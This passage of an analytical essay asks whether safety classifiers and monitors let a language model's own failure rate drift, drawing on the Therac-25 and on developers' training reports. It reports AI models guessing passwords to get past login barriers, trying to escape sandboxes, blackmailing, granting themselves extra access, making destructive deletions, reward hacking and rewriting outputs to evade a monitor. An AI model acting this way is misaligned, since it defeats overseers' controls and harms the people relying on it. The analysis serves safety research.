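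In language-model terms, the software was the core model and the interlocks were a safety layer. Both machines had the same defect, but the miss rate for it was close to zero in one and much higher in the other. Blown fuses had been a sign of core failures for as long as the Chicago centre had owned its machine, but nobody had connected them with the software. AECL's quality assurance manager did not know that the two machines shared some routines.

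The company's formal safety analysis in March 1983 could not have revealed the error because it left out programming mistakes, on the assumption that testing had already reduced them. It counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or random disturbances. It put the chance of the computer selecting the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion, without explaining the figure.

The accidents are strong evidence that a layer can hide a fault until a designer removes the layer, but weaker evidence that the layer caused the fault. Nobody knows whether the programmers took less care because of the interlocks. One person wrote the Therac-25's software, and Leveson and Turner could find nothing about that person's background. They did find that AECL had produced little documentation and had barely tested the software separately from the hardware, which could explain the errors even if the older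 machine's hardware had no influence.

The shared code did not get worse behind the interlocks either. An existing defect survived because the interlocks kept it from doing harm, as probably happened in the burying beetles that received parental care. Although this was only forgone improvement, the defect killed people once the interlocks were gone.

AECL eventually added a circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. Leveson and Turner conclude that safety is a property of the whole system in which software is used, and that reusing well-tried software does not guarantee safety in a new system. The Therac-20's record was evidence about its software and interlocks together. Likewise, a language model's good record behind classifiers is weak evidence about how it would behave in a product without them.

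### Planned and unnoticed relaxation

These cases differ in whether anyone measured the protected part's own failure rate, whether the relaxation was a choice, and whether the backup was independent.

| Case | Part's own failure rate | Was the relaxation chosen? | Was the backup independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk arrays | Counted in replacement records, but higher than the datasheets suggested | Yes, to save money | Partly, since disks share heat, age and manufacturing faults |
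| Challenger | Damage measured after flights, but no agreed failure rate | Yes, one flight at a time | No, joint movement and cold could disable it |
| Therac-20 and Therac-25 | Unknown, because nobody had traced the blown fuses to the software | AECL chose to drop interlocks without knowing what they had caught | Yes on the Therac-20, largely absent on the Therac-25 |

Relaxation is planned when a designer decides how often a part may fail, knows how often it does fail, and has tested how many of those failures the backup catches. If the backup misses a fraction *m* of the part's failures and the maximum acceptable system failure rate is *F*, the part's own failure rate can be as high as *F*/*m*. Relaxation goes unnoticed when any of these numbers is unknown, even if managers have approved every step. NASA's decisions were deliberate and documented, but they relied on a value of *m* that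 its own engineers had disputed since the late 1970s.

Disks are easier to manage in this way because their failures are hard to overlook. Somebody has to replace the broken disk and usually records the work. The Therac-20's interlocks blew a fuse each time they stopped the beam, but this looked like an electrical problem. When a classifier blocks a language model's answer, the developer can investigate why the model produced it and learn about the core failure rate. If the developer only counts the block as a success for the classifier, the model's fault can remain, as the Therac-20's did.

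Making a backup more independent of the part it protects can improve safety but make that part's faults harder to see. The Therac-20's interlocks worked so well because they did not depend on the software, and for the same reason they could hide its faults for years. The shuttle's backup ring was less independent and gave more warning, since inspectors could see burned rubber and soot after a flight. Backups can also lose their independence as technology changes. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a follow-up written 30 years after the accidents, that where engineers still use hardware backups, software often controls them. A single programming error could then disable both the backup and the part it protects, much as cold disabled both O-rings.

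## Whether training pressure passes through the safety layers

The Therac-20's blown fuses were evidence of faults in its software, but nobody told the programmers about them. Training gives a language model this kind of feedback, and whether safety layers weaken it depends mainly on what the grader is shown.

### How a score changes a model

A new language model first learns to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, largely through reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. OpenAI uses it to teach its models to reason before they answer and to follow its safety policies. One step works roughly like this:

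1. The model produces several answers to a prompt, or several attempts at a task.
2. A grader scores each one. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another AI model, or a model trained to predict human judgements.
3. An algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring outputs become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

None of these steps requires an output to reach a user, so a grader, unlike natural selection, can score the unprotected part directly.

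Take a single dangerous request, which the model answers harmfully with probability *p* and otherwise refuses. In the simplest version of the algorithm, each step lowers the log-odds of the harmful answer by an amount proportional to

*p* × (1 − *p*) × (score for refusing − average score for the harmful answer)

The difference between the two scores corresponds to *s*, the fitness cost of a defect. It is multiplied by *p* because training corrects only the failures it samples. If *p* is 1 in 1,000, a batch of 10,000 outputs contains about ten harmful answers to learn from.

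### When the grader reads the raw output

In the first arrangement, the safety layers run only in the finished product, so the grader scores exactly what the core model wrote. The difference between the scores is therefore the same however many classifiers the product will have, which makes the second premise of the argument from biology false for this training signal.

The grader can still be wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, mentions a case where a model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it. But a mistake like that would happen with or without safety layers.

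Developers can also make failures more common in training than in ordinary use. OpenAI does this by using GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to search for prompts the model handles badly, and then training the model on them. Like the plant breeder's practice of leaving seedlings unsprayed, this exposes weaknesses that protection might otherwise hide. In OpenAI's tests of prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, successful defences rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, an 18-fold drop in failures.

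### When the grader reads what the filter lets through

Now put a filter between the model and the grader. It replaces 99% of harmful answers with a standard refusal, and the grader gives +1 for a refusal and −1 for a harmful answer:

- **Scored before the filter:** refusing earns +1 and a harmful answer earns −1, a difference of 2.
- **Scored after the filter:** refusing earns +1 and a harmful answer earns 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98, a difference of 0.02.

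The pressure falls 100-fold, by the same factor *m* that reduces the fitness lost to a defect in Haldane's model. If each batch of 10,000 outputs contains ten harmful answers, the grader would now penalise one only about once in ten batches. The model wouldn't necessarily get worse, but training would do very little to repair damage from other causes.

The result depends on the score the grader gives a blocked answer. If that score were 0 instead of +1, a harmful answer would earn −0.01 on average and the difference would be 1.01, about half the original pressure. The score for a blocked answer has the same role here as *r*, the cost of a caught failure, has in the developer's budget.

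Robotics researchers often choose this arrangement because it keeps a robot safe while it learns. In *FAITH* (2026), a program proposes each of the robot's actions, a filter corrects the action if necessary, and the task reward contains no safety term. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents crossing a simulated grid with pools of lava, where a shield removed moves that were too risky from the agent's options. Shielded agents earned high rewards early and rarely broke the safety rule, while an unshielded agent learned the task reasonably well but broke the rule throughout training. According to the paper, one benefit of shielding is that the agent can focus on learning the task instead of learning how to avoid danger.

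*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also supports this mathematically. It proves that an agent trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind, as long as the same filter stays on afterwards. That condition matters because, as *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns, an agent may grow dependent on its filter and do badly without it, although engineers can reduce the problem. An agent can become dependent in one training run, whereas organisms take many generations to become dependent on a protective layer.

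Some pressure can get through the filter if interventions leave the agent worse off. The robots in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) experience the consequences when the filter overrides them, and they learn to "cooperate with the filter" by choosing strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides. But they learn to work with one particular filter, and the paper calls it critical to use the same one in deployment.

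Something similar has happened to language models, though the barriers were not designed as safety layers. While training Claude Mythos 5.1 to operate computers, Anthropic gave it some tasks that opened on a login screen without supplying a password. A wrong guess was not penalized and a correct one let the model continue, so training rewarded guessing common passwords. In a separate test on computers without this flaw, every Claude model that Anthropic evaluated guessed at credentials in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the barrier.

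Such a barrier can do worse than relax the pressure, because training can end up rewarding attempts to get past it. Suppose one attempt in ten gets past the barrier and earns 1, while a blocked attempt earns 0, as does stopping to report the problem. Trying then earns 0.1 on average, so training favours the attempt. A penalty for blocked attempts reverses this if it is larger than 1/9, because nine penalties then outweigh one success. The grader therefore has to score the attempt as well as its result.

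OpenAI reports that its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. It also tested how its models react when a second model blocks a command as unsafe. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, mostly by trying something similar, while Astra never did. OpenAI built this test after Astra had finished training, so Astra must have learned the restraint from other situations. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of penalties, because much else changed between the two models.

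### When the layer's verdict becomes the score

A developer can also lower an output's training score whenever a classifier or monitor flags it. This puts more pressure on the core model, because it is penalised for failures that the layer catches. But any output that passes the layer avoids the penalty, even if the model behaved badly, so this training can teach the model either to correct a fault or to hide it.

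Even without concealment, the benefit may be smaller than it looks. In a hypothetical case, a core model fails on 100 of every 100,000 requests, and a monitor catches 90 of those failures. Training on the monitor's verdict removes nine-tenths of the 90 failures it catches and none of the 10 it misses. The table compares this with training that reduces every kind of failure equally.

| Training | Core failures per 100,000 requests | Caught | Missed | Miss rate |
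|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 100 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| On the monitor's verdict | 19 | 9 | 10 | 53% |
| On an independent signal | 19 | 17.1 | 1.9 | 10% |

In the second row, the core model has improved about fivefold and the monitor raises a tenth as many alarms, yet just as many failures reach the world. Training on the monitor's alarms has already removed most of the failures it can detect, so the monitor adds much less as a safety layer. In practice, learning to avoid the detectable failures would probably also prevent some that the monitor can't detect, but how many is an empirical question.

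Researchers have begun to study this with probes, simple detectors that read a model's internal activity. *Features as Rewards* (2026) proposes using them to reward factually correct claims. It also explains why the usual alternative, a large AI model trained to predict human judgements, is easy to game. Many rules can fit a limited set of examples, and such a model may learn one that fails on new cases.

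*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compared two ways of using a probe to make a model less abusive. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate chosen examples, while direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers in which one counts as better. Probes still detected toxicity after preference training but not after supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy recovered in both cases when new probes were trained on the changed model, so the information was still there and only the old probe had stopped working. However, anyone can recognise toxic language from the output itself. A developer would most need a probe for deception, which is harder to check.

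*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines that harder case. The detector's accuracy affects which answers the training data favour. A model that reproduced the preferred answers would lie about 5% of the time if the detector caught every lie, and 73% of the time if it caught none. The relationship is linear, so a detector that missed one lie in ten would give a rate of about 12%. After the first stage of training, in which the model only imitated examples, its lying rate did not follow this line, perhaps because one pass through noisy data was too little to learn the pattern.

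A newer method lets the detector change along with the model. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes score fresh outputs at every training step, and the researchers either freeze the probes or keep updating them. They then check whether behaviour has improved and whether the unwanted property is still detectable. As the title indicates, the paper presents this as a way to train on a detector and still have one that works. A developer relying on the result would have to recheck detectability for each new model, since a negative result from the old probe could mean either that the property is gone or that the probe can no longer detect it.

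### Why developers hold some monitors back

Anthropic states that it does not directly train against its alignment audits, its deployment monitors or the monitors it runs during reinforcement learning. It compares them to a test set, which is data that researchers keep out of training to measure what a model has really learned. When a monitor reveals a problem, staff build a small separate evaluation that reproduces it and try out fixes on that. They take the training data for the fix from a third set of situations.

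One of Anthropic's stress tests suggests this caution is sensible. Its training monitor reliably detected about 90% of a set of reward hacks, which are ways of earning a high score without doing the task properly. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite some of the detected examples to make them harder for the monitor to notice. The monitor still rated all of them as severe after one attempt, but about 40% fell below that threshold after up to 50 attempts with feedback. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train against this monitor. A developer that did train against its monitor would give the model many attempts with feedback.

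The drawback of keeping the monitor out of the reward is that training doesn't immediately correct the core model for each failure the monitor finds. Anthropic's models sometimes resorted to blackmail when working as agents, and the fixes took several months to develop. Anthropic has deliberately left some other behaviours alone, including models reporting suspected wrongdoing on their own initiative, because it hasn't analysed the causes enough. With the monitor in the reward, training would have started to penalise these behaviours at once, but Anthropic would have had less reason to trust the monitor when it stopped flagging them.

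For biology, OpenAI trains the core model's refusals separately from its classifiers to "decorrelate our safeguards". This is meant to produce the outcome in the third row of the table, where the core model improves and the classifiers remain just as useful. Separate training doesn't guarantee independence, because shared threat scenarios or staff could give both layers the same blind spots.

The separation between training and monitoring is also imperfect in practice. Anthropic found that a technical error had given the reward code access to Mythos Preview's chain of thought in about 8% of its reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes may have trained the model to reason in ways that scored well, which matters because monitors rely on the chain of thought. Anthropic doesn't know how much effect the error had, and it also affected two earlier models. Anthropic also deliberately used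 filters that could read the chain of thought to help select transcripts from older models for Mythos Preview to imitate. This is a mild form of training on a safety layer's output. It also resembles supervised fine-tuning, the method that disabled the old probes in the toxicity experiment, though the detectors there were of a different kind.

A monitor may also stop working even if the developer has kept it out of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought, but Astra's reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. When OpenAI instructed the models to shape their reasoning text in specific ways, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. This ability grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why. A change in the core model can therefore raise a monitor's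 miss rate even if nobody has rewarded evasion.

### What blocked failures can teach

Grading the model's raw output maintains the pressure only in the kinds of situation that training includes. Before developers can add a new kind, somebody has to notice that the model handles it badly, and safety layers affect how often people notice.

In the opening example, a million requests produce 1,000 core failures, and ten of them get past the safety layers. A developer that learned only from complaints and incidents would have ten cases to study, instead of the 1,000 it would have had without the layers. If it logs and examines what the layers block, it can study the other 990 too, and the layers have already picked them out from the rest of the traffic. The ten that got through are still the most informative about what the layers miss.

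How much a blocked case reveals about the core model depends on where the safety layer acts. A classifier that stops an answer halfway leaves a record of what the core model was writing, but a filter that diverts the request beforehand leaves no answer from the core model to examine. This is a problem with Claude Fable 5.1, whose classifiers hand many cybersecurity requests to an older model. Anthropic reports that in one set of prompt-injection attacks on coding agents, run by the security firm Gray Swan, the older model served 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 directly, and none of those attacks succeeded.

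Even if the attempts were independent, zero failures in 369 would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.8%. The classifier had also not diverted any of these 369 requests, so they are weak evidence of how the core model would handle the requests it did divert. Sending those requests to the core model in a closed test would provide the missing evidence.

Logs can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an error on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use switched off the biology classifiers there, along with their logging. Contractors saw the core model's answers unblocked, as undiluted training pressure requires, but the classifiers recorded no failures to study. Anthropic later had another model search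 the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from people deliberately testing the safeguards.

When logging does work, developers may use what they learn to improve the layers instead of the core model. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, a help page about its consumer products, says the company may use conversations flagged for safety review to get better at detecting violations, including by training models for its Safeguards team. The page doesn't make clear whether the main Claude models also learn from these conversations. If they don't, the flags help lower *m* but not *p*. Shreesha and Levin's simulated embryos evolved similarly, with repair improving while the underlying genes improved little further.

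Monitoring has changed the core model's training in documented cases, usually after people had investigated the cause. During an internal pilot, Anthropic saw Mythos Preview give itself extra access, make destructive deletions and go beyond its assigned tasks. Anthropic then added training environments that provoke and penalise such behaviour. These environments don't reward finishing the task, so the model gains nothing from a subtler version of the same misconduct. Some begin after the mistake has happened and train the model to admit it and avoid making things worse.

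The password guessing led to similar changes. Anthropic audited all of its computer-use environments and found that about half either encouraged cheating or left an easy way to do it. It removed these from future training runs until it could improve them, and added environments that discourage cheating. External evaluators, not Anthropic's own tests, caught its models' recent misconduct in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic has since added tests for that behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no legitimate solution.

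OpenAI also included examples from production in Astra's biology safety training, and built some of its cybersecurity environments from records of real sessions. It does not say how many of these came from conversations that a safety layer had flagged or blocked.

### Which arrangement developers describe

The published accounts fit the first arrangement best. Both companies describe training the core model's own behaviour, and neither describes a product classifier that cleans up outputs before they are graded. Anthropic rules out direct training on its main monitors, with some listed exceptions, and OpenAI makes a narrower statement about the chain of thought. When the companies describe using failures found by monitors to improve the core model, they usually do so through new training environments and examples.

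The second arrangement still sometimes occurs, because agents train inside sandboxes and behind permission checks that stop some of their actions. Whether training pressure passes through these layers depends on whether the grader penalises blocked attempts. Sometimes it doesn't, as in the password guessing.

The documents leave out much of what an outsider would need to confirm this account. The system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes post-training only in general terms, as a process that makes the model's behaviour match Anthropic's published values. OpenAI credits part of Astra's progress to better grading during reinforcement learning but does not say what information each grader receives. Neither card gives the share of blocked conversations that staff investigate, or the share used to train the core model.

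On this evidence, the layers around a finished product do not automatically weaken the training signal the way a backup weakens natural selection. They can still weaken training indirectly if developers stop looking for failures that the layers already catch. Whether this happens depends on how a company chooses to use its staff time and computing power, rather than on the grader.

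## What could make a model less reliable when nothing mutates

The biological argument relies on mutations to cause damage automatically, but a language model's weights stay fixed after release. If a developer abandoned all safety work today, its existing models would handle the same requests just as reliably in ten years. The next version can be less reliable only if people do something that makes it less reliable.

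Mutations build up because they are frequent and inherited, and most are harmful because they are random. Four things might play a similar part for language models: fine-tuning by customers, the developer's training for new abilities, making smaller copies of a model, and changes in what people ask a model to do.

### Fine-tuning by customers

Fine-tuning is further training on a small dataset, usually to adapt a finished model to one kind of work. In 2023, researchers found that it made GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the data contained nothing harmful. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues tested how dependable this effect is in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on about 14,600 ordinary questions and answers, repeating each run with five random seeds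 (the numbers that determine the chance elements of training). They then gave the models 440 unsafe requests.

Every fine-tuned model complied more often than its original, and chance affected only the size of the increase. After four passes through one dataset, Llama complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the random seed. It lost much less of its safety when it learned from its own answers to the same questions, so the damage came mainly from the new material rather than from adjusting the weights.

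A customer could easily miss such damage. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless question-answering data raised one model's compliance with harmful requests by 53 percentage points but lowered its reasoning accuracy by only 5. A general safety test can also fail to reveal the damage. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a credit-risk assistant fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on generic tests fell by 4 points, but the assistant no longer refused any adversarial prompts about fair lending. In 96% of its answers to those prompts, it justified decisions by characteristics such as sex or religion.

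Training on a narrow subject can also cause misbehaviour far outside it. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on deliberately insecure code, gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from Llama-3.3-70B from 0% to 40.7%.

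A few bad examples don't usually have this effect. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment once a quarter of the health examples, or three-quarters of the coding examples, were bad. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports on six smaller models trained on equal parts narrow bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned, giving bad answers 18% of the time.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) interprets the effect as erosion of a model's earlier safety training, which would make it resemble decay. But Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. They trace it to a "toxic persona", a pattern of internal activity associated with morally questionable characters, which the bad examples strengthen. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used a model's internal activity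 before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards, so the damage is much less random than mutation.

Fine-tuning is common. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) arranged 1.86 million models from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, into family trees. Two models fine-tuned from the same parent tended to be more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would have had the opposite effect, which suggests that developers keep making the same kinds of change. However, the study compared listed traits such as licence, language and task, so it doesn't show whether failure rates also drift in one direction.

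In these open families, a fine-tuned model can inherit damage because it starts from its parent's weights. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) warns that organisations may reuse other people's versions without repeating the original safety training. Damage to a customer's version of a closed model usually isn't passed on, because the developer doesn't build its next model from that version. The developer can also protect the fine-tuning process. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before, probably because OpenAI had added safeguards.

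### Training for new abilities

Further training by the developer is a more serious candidate, because it happens before every major release and affects every customer. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared open models with versions given extra training in mathematical, scientific or coding reasoning. The originals complied with fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, and the reasoning versions with 60% to 95%.

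The reasoning models could still recognise harmful requests, labelling 95% to 99% of the same requests as unsafe when Yong and Bach asked them to classify them. But their chains of thought often contained excuses to comply, such as supposing that someone asking how to steal credit card details was a security professional testing a shop's defences. Training on as few as 1,000 examples produced this behaviour, even though none of the examples contained such excuses.

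Turning an ordinary chat model into a reasoning model can make it both more toxic and less willing to help, so the harm isn't always greater compliance. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing this. Training models to imitate written reasoning raised their average toxicity score from 17.7% to 41.9%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 31.4%. The models trained by imitation also refused 82.7% of harmless questions about ethics, up from 0.5%.

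These experiments isolate one part of training, whereas a commercial developer normally adds safety training, and the net result varies. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, gave models tasks in which breaking a rule was the easiest way to meet a performance target. They compared nine models with their predecessors and found misconduct less common in five and more common in four, but only two of the increases were clearly larger than chance would explain. The rate rose from 6.3% in GPT-5.1 to 21.2% in GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% in Grok 4.1 to 62.8% in Grok 4.20.

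*V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests whether attackers can compromise coding agents, gives a more favourable result. In 227 of 719 combinations of task and software setup, attackers compromised Claude Opus 4.6 but never compromised Opus 4.8 in four runs. Only seven combinations changed in the opposite direction.

Anthropic has some evidence of how training for new abilities can do harm. It trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, then put it in a simplified simulation where the only way to finish a hacking exercise was to attack Hugging Face. The variant did so in 38% of runs, while none of the eight production models Anthropic tested did. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking also explains most of the differences between those models in how often they try to leave a sandbox. Unlike mutation, this training pushes the model in a consistent direction, because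 the flawed tasks reward it for ignoring limits. More training on them makes the problem worse until somebody fixes the tasks or trains against the behaviour.

### Smaller copies

Quantisation makes a model smaller by storing each weight less precisely, so that it can run on a laptop or phone. Of everything people do to models, this rounding looks most like a copying error. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, rounded the weights of three small models to 4 bits. Two of them changed, in opposite directions:

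- **Qwen2.5-3B became less safe.** When Kaya supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the compressed model went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original.
- **Llama-3.2-3B complied less.** It fulfilled 34.8% of a set of jailbreak requests, compared with 45.0% for the original, but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style.

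Kaya then tested whether random changes of the same size would have a similar effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, changed compliance by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Applying the real errors in the opposite direction also reversed the estimated effect. So the result depended on exactly how each weight was rounded.

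This differs from biology, where random changes to a working part usually make it worse. A refusal rate is a balance between complying too readily and refusing too much, and a small random change can move it either way. The result covers only small models and changes of one size, and coarser rounding can have more one-sided effects. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) found that models rounded to 3 bits showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items on which the original models had shown none.

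Rounding damage is also unlikely to build up, because a developer can make each compressed copy from the original and has no reason to build its next flagship from a compressed copy. Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from a larger teacher's outputs, passes on more. In *Imprinting* (2026), students generally moved toward their teachers' tendency to accept or avoid harm on a test of management decisions, but not consistently on two tests of harmful requests.

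A student model can even turn out worse than a good teacher. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an attempt to make models safer by training them on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini. The students became easier to jailbreak, although the teacher had a failure rate of only 3.1%. The paper suggests that distillation can magnify a teacher's small flaws. *Information-Theoretic Reliability–Safety Bounds and Finite-Alignment Dynamics in AI Knowledge Distillation* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that losses could accumulate over generations if each student then taught the next.

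### The same model in a different job

A model can fail more often without any change to its weights if people start using it differently. Li and colleagues tested models on two nearly identical tasks, in which an agent checked experimental data against a statistical threshold and wrote a report. The models manipulated the data in 66.7% of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in 4.5% when it was for renewing a research grant. If journal submissions made up a tenth of these tasks and grant renewals the rest, the overall failure rate would be about 11%. If journal submissions grew to half, the rate would be about 36%.

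Longer sessions have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), almost all of the models' answers were safe at the start of a conversation, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh exchange with a user who kept pressing. If a developer's customers move from short chats to long agent sessions, *p* may therefore rise in practice while staying flat on single-question tests.

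In biological terms, this is a change of environment. Attackers look for weaknesses, and customers give models more ambitious work as the models' abilities grow, so the change isn't random. A successor faces the same users whether or not it shares any weights with the old model, so in one sense it inherits the change. But the developer can add the new uses to its tests and training, and it has no accumulated damage inside the model to undo.

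### What the next model inherits

Damage can accumulate in a developer's models only if something carries it from one model to the next. A successor may not inherit the damage, because it may start from newly trained weights or from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that is older than the damage. The developer can also teach each new model to refuse again. For example, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes general pre-training on a large body of data, followed by post-training that included demonstrations of correct refusals.

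However, developers reuse datasets, training tasks and graders, so a flawed task can harm each new model in the same way until somebody removes it. They may also train on text from older models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments where a model told to be obsessed with cats wrote number sequences, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats too. The paper attributes this to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the weights, so it may not happen in full training.

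A simple illustration shows how much inheritance matters. Suppose each release adds new core failures at a rate *u*, while safety training removes a fraction *s* of the failures inherited from the previous model. Then

next *p* = (1 − *s*) × *p* + *u*

and *p* settles at *u*/*s*. This is the same formula as mutation-selection balance, with the developer's repairs in place of natural selection. If the successor inherits nothing, *s* is effectively 1 and *p* simply equals the new damage, however many generations came before.

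Suppose *u* is 1 in 1,000 and the developer repairs half of the inherited failures, so *p* settles at 1 in 500. If good safety layers then lead the developer to repair only a tenth, *p* rises towards 1 in 100. After ten releases it would be about 1 in 140, so a decline in AI would need far fewer generations than the thousand in the biological example. A company that releases a model every two months would reach that point in less than two years.

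There is little sign of such a steady rise so far. Anthropic tested eight of its models on two kinds of simulated task, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted limits and ordinary technical work that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Claude model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
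|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 was much worse than earlier models in the hacking exercise, but the problem was smaller in its successors. Anthropic believes that removing exploitable training tasks helped. It also found that adding alignment training reduced a related tendency to misread evidence in ways that justify carrying on. The rates are uncertain because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the models often correctly guessed that the situation was simulated.

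Google's open Gemma models show a similar rise and fall in vulnerability to jailbreaks. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), an automated search for jailbreaks succeeded 19.0% of the time against Gemma 2, 33.7% against Gemma 3 and 12.3% against Gemma 4. An attack that produced harmful content from one generation worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. If each model had inherited its predecessor's weaknesses, many more of the old attacks should have kept working. Each model had only three search runs, so the differences in the overall rates are suggestive at best.

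### Reliability lost without damage

Reliability can also decay by Frank's economic route, without any of these sources of damage. A developer can buy less safety data and testing for the next model, or decide that the core model should refuse less often.

A model that refuses fewer harmless requests will also answer more harmful ones, unless it gets better at telling them apart. Suppose the developer gains 1 from a useful answer to a harmless request and loses 1,000 from a harmful answer that reaches the world. Without layers, the developer gains on average from answering a doubtful request only if the chance that it is harmful is below about 1 in 1,000. Layers that stop 99% of harmful answers cut the average loss from giving one to 10, if the developer loses nothing from caught failures. Answering is then worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is below 1 in 11. A developer that retrained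 its model accordingly would annoy fewer honest customers, but *p* would rise even though the model was as good as ever at recognising danger.

Developers have this kind of control. Astra's refusal boundary is adjustable, and OpenAI produced the version of GPT-4o without safety training by leaving refusals out of the data. Both examples show that a large change in refusals can be deliberate, though neither shows that a company has relaxed a public model because of its safety layers.

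The repair experiments also suggest that developers' choices matter more than damage in the long run. Yong and Bach restored refusal rates above 95% in one reasoning model by including 50 safety examples in its training. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated emergent misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. Subtler faults may be much harder to find and fix, as Anthropic's difficulties with Mythos 5 suggest. But when so few examples can repair a fault, its persistence for several generations probably means that nobody looked for it or that somebody decided not to fix it.

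The economic route is therefore the more plausible cause of a lasting decline in large developers' models. Training for new abilities does plenty of damage, but the developer decides how much of it to repair. Inherited damage is a more plausible cause in open models that pass from one customer to another, because the people who fine-tune them often have neither the safety data nor a reason to test for what the models have lost.

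To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to run a fixed set of requests, with the safety layers off, on at least four or five successive models whose ancestry is known. If the damage is inherited, *p* should rise along a line of descent, the same requests should keep failing, and a model trained from scratch on the same data should do better. If the fault lies in the data or training tasks, the model trained from scratch should fail just as often. If the developer has chosen to make the models refuse less, they should comply with more harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones.

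Comparing only two models can be misleading. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) measured the gap between how often AI-written code works and how often it is also secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap was narrower for the newest version than for the first, but it had widened in between. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that attacks were more successful against newer GPT and Claude models and less successful against newer Pixtral and Qwen models. It tested only two rounds of models, which isn't enough to show whether either change was part of a trend.

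Published results are also hard to compare over time. In its GPT-5.6 documents, OpenAI says it introduced harder tests because models had nearly reached the top score on the old ones. It also says its figures for older models come from their latest versions, which may differ from the ones it launched. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists October 2026 updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, so a model's name doesn't guarantee the same weights. OpenAI does retest Astra against jailbreaks that worked in earlier testing. If it published results from those retests, run with the safety layers off, for each set of weights, outsiders could see whether old weaknesses return.

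## What developers' records show about models and their layers

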